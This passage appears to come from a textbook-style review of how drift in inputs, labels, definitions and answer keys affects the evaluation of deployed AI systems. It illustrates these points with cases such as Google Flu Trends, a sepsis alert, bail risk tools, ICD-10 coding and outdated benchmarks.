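The screening tool in the earlier example of partial verification had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose that the disease becomes twice as common among the 1,000 people it screens:

| | 10% are ill | 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 of 900 | 80 of 800 |
| Share of people flagged | 17% | 24% |
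| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 67% |

The tool treats ill and healthy people exactly as before, but its flags are now right much more often. An evaluator who sees only the flags can still work out the new prevalence, π. The tool flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, so

share flagged = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π)

π = (share flagged − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.20.

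This assumes that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, which is true under label shift because ill people look the same as before and so do healthy people. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) makes the same assumption to detect a change in the mix of correct answers as cases arrive, without knowing any of those answers.

If the assumption is false, the formula still gives 20%, and nothing in the flags shows the mistake. A rise from 17% to 24% has other possible explanations:

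| Why the tool now flags 24% | People who are ill | Flags that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is more common (label shift) | 20% | 67% | 88% |
| More people look suspicious, and each is as likely to be ill as before (input shift) | 13% | 47% | 85% |
| A new machine makes more healthy people look ill | 10% | 33% | 82% |

The input-shift row treats all flagged people as alike and all unflagged people as alike. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general version of this problem. Even if an evaluator knows that the change is either input shift or label shift, no single method estimates the accuracy correctly in both cases. The evaluator has to find out which it is from evidence other than the unlabelled data, such as a record of when the hospital replaced its machines.

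### A change that leaves no trace

Suppose the tool reads mammograms and doctors stop counting ductal carcinoma in situ as cancer, as in the earlier example of concept drift. If 20 of the tool's 80 correct flags were for this condition, only 60 of the 170 flags are now correct, and the share of correct flags falls from 47% to 35%. But the women, their images and the tool's scores have not changed.

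No test on unlabelled data can detect a change in the correct answers if the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays the same. Any such test calculates something from the inputs and the system's outputs, and the outputs depend only on the inputs, so the result has the same distribution before and after the change. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time will still go off 5% of the time after the change, however much accuracy the system has lost and however much unlabelled data is collected.

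Garg and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and answers, and of the new distribution of inputs, is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. The assumptions must also leave only one possibility for the new P(Y|X), which makes estimating accuracy as hard as finding the best possible predictor. Every label-free method therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed, whether or not its developers state it.

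Real changes often affect both the inputs and the correct answers. If a new illness alters both the symptoms patients report and the correct diagnosis, a test on the symptoms may detect the change. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that evaluators without labels aren't limited to detecting input shift, particularly when they can make further assumptions.

### Comparing new cases with old ones

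The most direct way to detect drift without labels is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same distribution. Such a test is easy for a single number, such as age, but hard for images with thousands of pixels. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing.

The best method overall used the image classifier's own outputs. For each of ten classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, the classifier gives a probability that the image belongs to it. A separate test for each class measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these probabilities on old and new images. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so each test has to meet a threshold ten times as strict.

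Across all the artificial changes that Rabanser and colleagues tried, this method detected 47% from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. It detected 82% of large changes from 100 images but only 14% of small ones. Removing some images of one class, a form of label shift, was among the hardest changes to detect. The method detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

The tests also flagged harmless changes. In one experiment, the classifier learned to recognise 100 objects photographed from one side, and the new images showed them from the other side. The test correctly found a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The test even found a difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, although most people treat that split as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which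 doesn't affect accuracy.

Large samples make such alarms more common. If the share of women over 60 at a screening service rises from 50% to 51%, a test will probably miss the change with 1,000 women from each period but will almost certainly detect it with 100,000. The test measures how strong the evidence for a difference is, so it can flag a difference that is too small to matter.

To check whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell new cases from old ones, then having someone label the new cases that look least like the old ones. If the original system does badly on these, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this needed far fewer labels than labelling every case would, but someone who knows the correct answers still has to provide them.

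### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, which an evaluator can use to estimate accuracy on unlabelled cases. The average confidence is often too high an estimate, because classifiers tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar cases. Garg and colleagues propose setting a threshold instead, chosen so that the share of labelled cases above it matches the classifier's accuracy on those cases. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 labelled cases right, and 900 of the 1,000 have a confidence above 0.7. The evaluator uses 0.7 as the threshold. If 820 of 1,000 new, unlabelled cases are above it, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

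The threshold will misclassify some answers, but the estimate is still correct as long as the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on new versions of the ImageNet photographs. After both methods were adjusted for overconfidence in the same way, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for averaging the confidences. But the errors were much larger on four datasets that contained unfamiliar varieties of familiar categories, such as animals of a kind missing from the training images. The average errors on these datasets ranged from about 7 to 18 points. An estimate that is 18 points off is of little use for deciding whether to withdraw a tool, and an evaluator without labels can't tell whether the new cases are of this kind.

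Another approach is to train several models on the same data and track how often they disagree about new cases, since each disagreement means at least one of them is wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a monitor meant to ignore harmless changes, and report in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that it worked on a large set of hospital data. But models trained on the same answers can keep agreeing with one another after the correct answer changes.

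### Alarms that run continuously

A hospital that runs a drift test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a sequential test that avoids this. It calculates a lower limit for the system's average error since deployment, set low enough to hold at all times simultaneously. The alarm goes off only if this limit rises above the original error rate plus a tolerance. This keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm below a level the evaluator chooses, whatever type of drift occurs. The method needs at least some correct answers, though they can arrive late.

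*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the correct answers with a second model's predictions of which cases the original model will get badly wrong. Predicting these errors can be easier than the original task. For example, one image classifier did badly on men with blond hair, so the second model mainly had to recognise such men.

Suppose that in the old, labelled data the first model makes large errors on 10% of cases. The second model marks 8% of all cases as risky, made up of 6% where the first model does make a large error and 2% that are false warnings. After deployment, the second model marks 15% of cases. If false warnings are still at most 2% of all cases, the first model must be making large errors on at least 13%, which is more than the original 10%. The full method also allows for chance.

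The guarantee against false alarms depends on false warnings not becoming more common. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim this is always exactly true, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed drift. The second model learned from old answers which cases are difficult, so if the right answer changes for a case that used to be easy, the model will still mark it as safe.

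In their largest test on natural changes, models used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each model was trained on one state's 2014 data and then tested on data from other states and from years up to 2018. The detector caught 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error caught 1%. Because the test counted any rise in error as harmful, some of the changes the detector missed may have been too small to matter. Even so, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is as accurate as before.

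### How well alarms match real losses

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared several monitors with the actual error of an AI model for radio networks. The researchers set each monitor to give false alarms 5% of the time under familiar radio conditions, then changed the conditions. A monitor that tracked changes in the model's inputs went off in 43% of time windows after one harmless change, but in only 13% of windows in which the model had become much worse. Another, which tracked changes in the model's internal activity, went off in 59% of windows under conditions absent from the model's training data, although the model's error there had hardly risen.

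Combining data from five windows made these monitors give false alarms more often, because the harmless changes were real and more data made them easier to detect. With the same five windows, a monitor that estimated the model's error from held-out data detected 96% of the harmful cases and gave false alarms in 8% of the harmless ones. Suitable held-out data is probably much easier to get for radio signals than for diagnoses. The percentages apply to one model under particular conditions, but they show that an input monitor can be misleading about accuracy, raising alarms more often when nothing is wrong than when something is.

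*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives an example of the opposite failure. In its simulation, the share of a classifier's flags that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. One monitor, which compared 22 input features separately, gave occasional alerts, but they came both before and during the drift and were unrelated to its size.

### How long the answers take

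Measuring the error rate directly avoids these problems, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that this depends on having correct answers. If only P(Y|X) changes, the data can't reveal it before the first answers from after the change arrive, and a few answers are rarely enough. The earliest date at which an evaluator can expect to know is therefore

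date of the change + delay in the answers + time to collect enough cases.

Suppose a breast screening service follows women for 39 months, as in the British study by Kelly and colleagues, and the sensitivity of its AI reader falls from 80% to 70% on 1 January 2026 without any change in the images. The women screened that day complete their follow-up on 1 April 2029. Detecting this drop requires results from about 150 women with cancer. If the service screens 30 such women a month, it will have enough results around September 2029, more than three and a half years after the change.

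Shorter delays matter too. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* assumes 300 cases a day. When correct answers were available immediately, an alarm based on them went off soon after the decline began. With a week's delay, the system would have handled another 2,100 cases before the first relevant answer arrived.

Some errors also take longer to discover than others. If the AI reader starts to flag more healthy women, biopsies will show this within weeks, but if it starts to miss more cancers, the service may not know for years. An evaluator who uses only the answers available so far will therefore have a biased sample. In lending, for example, a borrower can default on a 12-month loan in the third month but can't finish repaying on schedule until the twelfth. After three months, every loan with a known outcome may be a default.

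Paying specialists to label a random sample of recent cases can reduce the wait to days, though their labels are opinions rather than outcomes. Someone who knows about the cause of a change, such as a new official definition of a disease, can also act before any outcomes arrive.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to get around a delay of this kind. It used the frequency of 45 search queries to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, one to two weeks before the official figures came out. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google recalibrated it. In the winter of 2012–13, it greatly overestimated the amount of flu and put the peak three weeks too late.

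*The Parable of Google Flu* reports that by February 2013 Google's flu estimates were more than double the official figures. They had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google's changes to its search engine probably contributed. It announced in 2011 that it was suggesting related searches, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Alarming news reports may also have led healthy people to search for flu, but a panic in one winter can't explain two years of errors.

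A test on the inputs could have shown that people were searching for flu more often, but not whether more of them were ill. An evaluator who sees the share of flags rise from 17% to 24% has the same difficulty.

Official flu figures were only weeks behind, so they could be used to correct Google Flu Trends. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) corrected each week's estimate using the official figures and Google's estimates from the preceding weeks. This reduced the average squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrections used only figures available at the time of each estimate, but Kandula and Shaman chose the method after the failure of Google Flu Trends was well known.

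They also argue that earlier studies had judged Google too harshly. The official figures first appear six days after the end of a week, when some doctors haven't yet reported, and become final two or three weeks later at the earliest. Measured against the final figures, Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of the first official figures in a typical season, and 33 times in 2012–13. The system therefore appears to have done better in ordinary seasons than the earlier studies suggested, but that one winter was exceptionally bad. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

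### A sepsis alert during COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from the health-records company Epic Systems to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many.

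In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, while alerts rose from 953 to 1,363.

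The missing patients can't account for the whole increase. Even if none of them would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients, more false alarms or both. The study didn't measure whether the alerts were right, so it can't show which. Michigan could justify the pause without knowing, since even accurate alerts can overwhelm nurses who have no time to respond to them.

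There is only weak evidence that drift made the model less accurate in this episode, although people often cite it as an example. Later work suggests that the model wasn't very accurate in normal times either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with its 2022 successor, using data from 2023 to 2025. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the old model's alerts were right, compared with 13% to 26% of the new model's, depending on the hospital system. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

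A different sepsis model provides better evidence of lost accuracy. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed about one more case and gave 7 more false alarms than in the earlier period.

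The nurses at Michigan noticed the problem without a statistical test. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine, gives clinicians a checklist for recognising such problems, which includes checking whether new types of equipment supply the model's data. Clinicians can also use the checklist to identify the cause of a problem, which they can't do from the number of alerts alone.

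### Models that age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how common such declines are. They trained four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each deployment, the model learned from one year of data and then made predictions at a randomly chosen later time. They divided its average squared error at that time by its average squared error just after training, so a ratio of 2 means the error had doubled.

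Models got worse with age in 91% of the combinations. Some declined slowly, while others worked well for a year or so and then failed abruptly. In some cases the median error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, so an evaluator who tracked only the median would have missed the problem. Errors in the flight-delay and waiting-time models also rose and fell over the year, although the data showed no obvious seasonal pattern.

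*High Time for Pathology AI* warns that the 91% isn't an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade. All the models predicted quantities that vary from day to day, such as tomorrow's temperature, and a tool that recognises tumours may well age more slowly. The figure also doesn't measure how serious the decline was, since it covers gradual ageing as well as sudden failure.

Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data can't by itself explain why models fail. On one weather dataset, a neural network became inaccurate after about a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate for several. This shows that the choice of model matters a great deal and that visible changes in the data are a poor guide to when a model will fail. But a fixed model's average error can't change unless the joint distribution P(X, Y) does, so the data must have changed somehow, even if nobody could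 see it in a graph. Some models were more sensitive to that change than others.

Regularly retraining the model to correct for drift requires recent correct answers, so it faces the same delay as measuring the error. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends investigating the cause of the drift first. If the cause is a faulty scanner, repairing it makes more sense than training the model to read bad images.

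## When social or policy change alters the right answer

A falling score is harder to explain when nothing has broken. A legislature, a medical society or a website's managers may have decided that a different answer is correct, or people may now see the same words differently.

Suppose an AI tool that warns of high blood pressure used to match a clinic's records for 90% of patients and now matches them for 80%. The clinic may be seeing older patients, who are harder to judge. Its new software may file some diagnoses under a different code, even though doctors' diagnoses haven't changed. Or a medical society may have lowered the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure. Retraining could help with the older patients. If the codes changed, someone should correct the records, and if the threshold changed, the clinic has to decide which threshold the tool should apply. The formal definition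 of concept drift doesn't distinguish a new code from a new threshold, because in both cases the recorded answer changes for the same input.

### Risk scores from before bail reform

Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, warned that US courts were adopting risk tools as part of bail reforms that would make the tools' data obsolete. The tools base their estimates on what people did after release under the old rules. Reforms often add help such as text-message reminders, which make the same defendant more likely to appear in court. A tool trained on older data can't account for this, so it will tend to overstate the risk that defendants will miss court, producing what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions".

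Suppose that defendants fall into three groups of equal size, and that reminders cut missed court dates by 40% in each:

| Group | Tool's estimate, from old data | Share who miss court after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10% | 6% |
| Medium risk | 20% | 12% |
| High risk | 40% | 24% |

A judge who releases only people with a risk below 15% should now release the medium group, but would keep them in jail based on the tool's estimate of 20%. An audit that measured only AUC would miss this error because the groups are still in the right order, so AUC falls only from 0.69 to 0.67. Comparing the estimated rates with the actual ones would reveal it.

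New York offers a partial test of the argument. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency interviews people after arrest and gives the judge a risk score and a recommendation. Two research teams developed the current version of the score from data on arrests between 2009 and 2015. It came into use shortly before January 2020, when a state law ended bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies and required courts to remind people of their court dates. According to the Vera Institute of Justice (2023), an advocacy group, the rate of missed court dates in the city fell from 15% in 2019 to 9% in 2021.

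The reminders may not account for all of the improvement. Judicature's *Empirical Evidence* reports that reminders reduce missed court dates, but the pandemic also disrupted the courts in those years. Outside New York City, the rate hardly changed (17% in 2019 and 18% in 2021), although the same law applied.

*Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) retested the tool on cases from 2022 and 2023. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) reports that its AUC was 0.796, better than in an earlier test on cases from 2014. Of the released defendants with the best possible score, 96% attended every court date, compared with fewer than half of those with the worst scores. The tool therefore still distinguished reliable defendants from unreliable ones after the reform. Part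 of the improvement may have come from a wider range of people being free before trial, which makes ranking them easier.

Koepke and Robinson's warning was about the level of risk, so a good ranking doesn't address it. Judges receive a report that includes an estimated appearance rate, and CJA planned from the start to update these rates once it had enough new data. CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026) announced new rates in March 2026, six years after the reform.

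It is unclear how much harm any overestimates did in the meantime. From 2021 to 2023 the tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of defendants, so an exaggerated risk could have changed the recommendation for at most the other 12%. Judges also often departed from the tool, following only 30% of its recommendations to release in violent felony cases. Of the people who were released as the tool recommended, 90% attended every court date, but nobody knows how many of those kept in jail would have done so.

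Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, defend such tools on more general grounds. Without a tool, a judge has only a few minutes to assess the risk from documents. They argue that a tool only has to improve on this, and that its faults are easier to fix than a judge's biases. A judge's experience may also date from before the reform, which strengthens their argument. But a judge who knows about the reminders can allow for them immediately, while a tool needs new data.

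Desmarais and colleagues want developers to retest the tools at reasonable intervals. Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, cite professional advice to retest them every two to three years. They retested a widely used tool on 22,387 cases from one New Mexico county between July 2017 and June 2023. An average over six years can hide a recent decline, so a retest meant to detect one should also report results for the latest cases separately.

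The New York law also changed the right answer about when to set bail. For many misdemeanours, a judge could lawfully set bail on 31 December 2019 but not the next day, even though the defendant's chance of returning to court was the same. A tool that advises judges on when to set bail therefore needs correcting for the change, although a tool that predicts court attendance does not.

### New codes for the same illnesses

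In October 2015, American healthcare providers switched from one set of diagnosis codes, ICD-9-CM, to a more detailed one, ICD-10-CM. The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. Analysts use software to group the codes into categories such as "heart attack". Ellis, Hsu and colleagues examined how the switch affected three such groupings in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (2020), using insurance claims from 2010 to 2017 that covered at least 18 million people each month.

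The US government uses a grouping of 127 diagnosis categories to distribute money among health insurers. In this grouping, the rate of heart attacks rose by 131.5% that October, diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4%, and completed pregnancies with complications fell by 54.5%. The rates for 20 of the categories changed by at least a fifth.

Ellis and colleagues traced the rise in recorded heart attacks to a change in the government's grouping, rather than a sudden increase in illness among Americans. In 2015, that grouping began to count a type of heart attack that doesn't produce one of the typical signs on a heart tracing. A second grouping already counted this type and showed no meaningful change in heart attacks. The age, sex and insurance of the people in the data also hardly changed.

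The diabetes figures have a similar explanation. Under the old system, a patient with diabetes and low blood sugar might receive two codes. The new system has a single code for the combination, which the software counts as diabetes with a complication. For every 10,000 people, about 25 more were counted as having diabetes with chronic complications and 22 fewer as having diabetes without complications, so most of the change probably came from reclassifying patients.

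Suppose a model had identified every patient in the old heart-attack category and kept flagging the same kinds of patient after the category was broadened. Its sensitivity would fall from 100% to 43% because the category now contains 2.3 times as many people, even though the model would be no worse at the task it had learned.

The size of such jumps depends on how the codes are grouped. None of the World Health Organization's 19 broad chapters changed by as much as 20%, presumably because most patients with new codes stayed in the same chapter. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* cites a study of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, in which the changes ranged from −8.9% for irregular heartbeats to +10.9% for psychoses.

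Some categories also changed gradually. In the 26 months after the switch, diabetes with acute complications rose 24% above its earlier trend. Coders may have been learning to use the new codes, but there may also have been more patients with the condition. A sudden jump in the month of the switch is much easier to attribute to the codes.

### New definitions of illness

Sometimes the standard changes. In 2017, two American heart associations lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. *Potential US Population Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Muntner et al., 2018) applied both definitions to the same national survey. The share of adults with high blood pressure rose from 31.9% to 45.6%. Since the people and their measurements were the same, the whole increase came from the definition.

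The share of adults for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%. A tool that diagnoses high blood pressure would therefore need a large correction, while a tool that suggests who should take drugs would need only a small one.

A new formula can raise some patients' results and lower others'. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A result that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. The standard American formula used to give Black patients a result about 16% higher than other patients with the same age, sex and creatinine level. In 2021, two US kidney organisations recommended a formula that ignores race.

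For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, the old kidney-function formula gave 63 if he was Black and 54 if he wasn't. The new one gives 58 in both cases, so the Black patient now falls below the threshold of 60. At a level of 1.33, a man who isn't Black moves from 58 to 61 and out of the disease category. If similar numbers of patients moved in each direction, an evaluator who tracked only the total number of cases would see little change, but a tool trained on the old results would be wrong about different patients than before.

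### Posts that break the rules for a few months

A post that broke Facebook's rules one month could comply with them a few months later. In February 2021, the company began removing claims that people had manufactured the COVID-19 virus. It stopped in late May, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. If a model trained on moderators' decisions from March had flagged such a post, the flag would have been correct in April but incorrect in June. The opposite happened with Holocaust denial, which Facebook generally allowed until October 2020 and then banned.

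Neither decision affected whether the claims were true. Evaluators therefore need separate labels for whether a post is false, which must be checked against evidence about the virus, and whether it broke the rules on a certain date, which must be checked against the rules in force that day. Moderators may take time to learn a new rule, so labels from the weeks after a change may reflect a mix of the old and new rules.

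### When readers change

Social standards rarely change on a date that an evaluator can look up. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, tracked the meanings of words over two centuries by recording which words appeared near them. "Gay" first appeared near words like "cheerful" and later near words like "lesbian", while "broadcast" shifted from sowing seeds to radio and television. A model trained on old texts could misread a new one even if every label in its training data was correct.

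People living at the same time also judge the same text differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to rate how toxic posts were. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A company's labels can therefore change when it hires annotators from a different background, even if no one's views have changed.

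A person's standard can shift during a single experiment. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to pick out blue dots among purple ones. When blue dots became rare, the volunteers began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when volunteers looked for threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Moderators might similarly start to flag milder posts once the worst abuse has gone, in which case the change in the mix of cases would also change the standard.

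These studies show several ways labels can change without any announcement. None of them compares how people from different decades judge the same posts, which would be the most direct evidence that social standards have changed.

### Was the old label wrong?

Suppose annotators labelled a joke harmless in 2005 and annotators today label it offensive. One view is that the old label was right for its time. If the 2005 annotators had to predict how readers would take the joke, they were answering a question about readers in 2005 and may have answered it correctly. Similarly, a reader in 1850 who took "a gay party" to mean a cheerful one understood the phrase correctly. It also seems unfair to mark a system wrong for following the standard its users had set.

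The other view is that the annotators of 2005 made a mistake. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Most people would now say that this had always been wrong and that the psychiatrists eventually recognised it. If a label only had to match the opinions of its time, nobody could call a widespread prejudice mistaken while it was still widespread. The joke may also have hurt people in 2005 whom the annotators never asked.

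Which view fits depends largely on the question the annotators answered. If they were asked whether most users in 2005 would find the joke offensive, the correct answer stays the same even when later readers disagree. But their agreement was only evidence about whether the joke demeans people, since that isn't a question about what most users think. Agreement among annotators today is also only evidence, and their labels may look just as mistaken in 2045. Many annotators are just asked whether a text is offensive, which could mean either question. An evaluator can avoid losing information by keeping the old label and its date next to the new one.

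### Answer keys that go out of date

Factual questions are less open to this dispute, but their answers change too. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, lists China as the most populous country, so it marks a model wrong for answering India. An outdated answer is a different fault from one that was wrong from the start, but the two are hard to tell apart here. The United Nations estimated that India overtook China in April 2023, and SelfAware took some of its questions from older datasets.

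Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five popular tests of factual knowledge. They selected the questions whose answers can change over time, searched the internet for current answers, and compared these with the keys and with the responses of eight AI models. The percentages below refer only to the time-sensitive questions:

| Benchmark | Answers in the key that no longer matched | Questions on which a model lost credit for a current answer |
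|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 37% | 9% to 20% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 64% | 8% to 17% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 24% | 10% to 24% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 37% | 8% to 23% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 28% | 11% to 22% |

The effect on a model's total score is smaller, because most questions in such tests may have stable answers. If a tenth of the questions were time-sensitive and a model lost credit on 20% of those, its total score would be 2 percentage points too low. An outdated key can also distort comparisons between models, because a model with outdated knowledge might lose nothing.

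The figures for outdated answers are probably too high. People judged only about 90% of a sample of the internet search answers accurate. If the other 10% also counted as disagreements with the key, the real share of outdated answers in Natural Questions would be about 16% instead of 24%. The 64% for BoolQ is especially doubtful because its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random guesses would disagree with the key only half the time.

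Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models lose more credit because they have more often learned the current answer. Their results only partly support this. GPT-4o mini lost credit often, but the small Llama 3.2 model, released two months later, lost credit much less often. How much a model has learned may matter more than when it was released. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, and none was among the largest of its time.

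In BoolQ, the correct answer can also depend on how the task is worded. Each question comes with a passage, and models gave more outdated answers when they could read it. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a sign that outdated passages make the problem worse. But if the task is to answer from the passage, the old answer is still correct. Adding a date to the question, such as "as of May 2023", would remove the ambiguity.

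The correct answer can also change when someone edits a database. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) tested AI agents in AppWorld, a simulation of apps for payments, music, email and other tasks. An agent might have to repay whoever has a certain phone number. Between sessions, Ren and Zhang could give that number to a different contact without telling the agent. AppWorld's original scorer compares results with the answer from before the change, so after the change it marks correct behaviour as a failure.

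Ren and Zhang recalculated the answers for their own benchmark, StaleWorld, in 3,608 versions of its simulated world and checked them with a program. Correcting the answer key for each change separately wouldn't have been enough, because in 40 of 678 tasks a change meant to affect the answer interacted with a supposedly irrelevant one and altered the details of the correct result.

The choice of answer key could reverse the ranking of two agents. On questions that required an answer rather than an action, an agent that reused its notes from earlier sessions gave the outdated answer in 97% of attempts after the change, while an agent without notes never did. The old key would make the agent with notes look almost perfect and the other appear to fail. With the new key, the agent with notes succeeded in 18% of attempts on a set of 700 tasks that included actions, compared with 69% for the agent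 without notes. In an unchanged copy of the world, the agent with notes did better, by 83% to 72%, so the tasks weren't too hard for it.

### Labelling one sample under both rules

Muntner and colleagues could isolate the effect of a new definition because they applied both definitions to the same people. An evaluator can do the same with an AI system's score. The evaluator takes a random sample of old cases and the answers the system gave at the time, and asks experts to label the cases under the new rules without seeing the old labels or the system's answers. The experts also label a sample of new cases under the new rules. Suppose the system's scores come out like this:

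| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Old cases** | 90% | 82% |
| **New cases** | Not measured | 78% |

The score has fallen by 12 percentage points. Replacing the old rules with the new ones on the same cases caused 8 points of the drop, and replacing the old cases with new ones under the same rules caused the other 4.

The 8-point effect of the new rules can be measured more precisely than the 4-point effect of the new cases. Suppose each sample contains 500 cases, and the new rules turn 50 of the system's right answers into wrong ones and 10 of its wrong answers into right ones. Only those 60 cases contribute to the margin of error for the effect of the rules, which is about 3 points either way. Comparing old and new cases involves two separate samples, so the margin is about 5 points. The evaluator can be fairly sure that the rules lowered the score, but the difference between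 old and new cases could be due to chance.

The split can also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the experts fill the empty cell by labelling the new cases under the old rules, and the system scores 88%. If the cases change first, they account for only 2 points and the rules for 10. Both splits are correct, but they differ because the new rules affect more of the system's answers among the new cases. Perhaps more patients now have a blood pressure between the old and new thresholds. An evaluator can report both splits, or average them to get 9 points for the rules and 3 for the cases.

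Relabelling is easy when the records contain the necessary facts. A computer can apply a new blood-pressure threshold to a million old measurements in seconds. Diagnosis codes are harder to relabel, because only 5% of the ICD-9-CM codes correspond exactly to one ICD-10-CM code, and an old record may lack the detail that a new code requires. When moderation rules change, people usually have to read the posts again.

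Today's experts may also apply the old rules differently from the original annotators. The evaluator can check this by having the experts relabel some old cases under the old rules and comparing their labels with the original ones. Mixing old and new cases in random order also helps, because the experts' standards could otherwise shift between the two samples, as happened with the blue dots.

Even with these precautions, the 4 points attributed to the cases include the effects of every other difference between the two periods. The new cases may be harder, the images may be worse, or staff may record less information. The comparison also doesn't show whether the new rules are better than the old ones. If the old rules were wrong, the system's 90% score measured how well it applied the wrong rules.

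The method works least well when a reform changes what people do. An evaluator can apply New York's bail law to a defendant from 2015, because the law depends largely on the charge. But nobody can find out whether that defendant would have come to court if reminded. Later defendants received reminders, but they may differ from earlier ones in other ways, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the reminders with the effect of who was released. Sending reminders to a random half of defendants would separate these effects, but a court can't do that where the law requires reminders for everyone.

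## When the audited model or the grader changes

Relabelling old cases can separate the effect of new rules from the effect of new cases only if the AI system and its graders have stayed the same. An organisation that runs its own model knows when the model changes, but one that uses a provider's model may not, because the provider can change the model without changing its name.

### How a model changes behind its name

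*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but serves it differently, for instance with new infrastructure, a new safety filter or different default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model or withdraws it.

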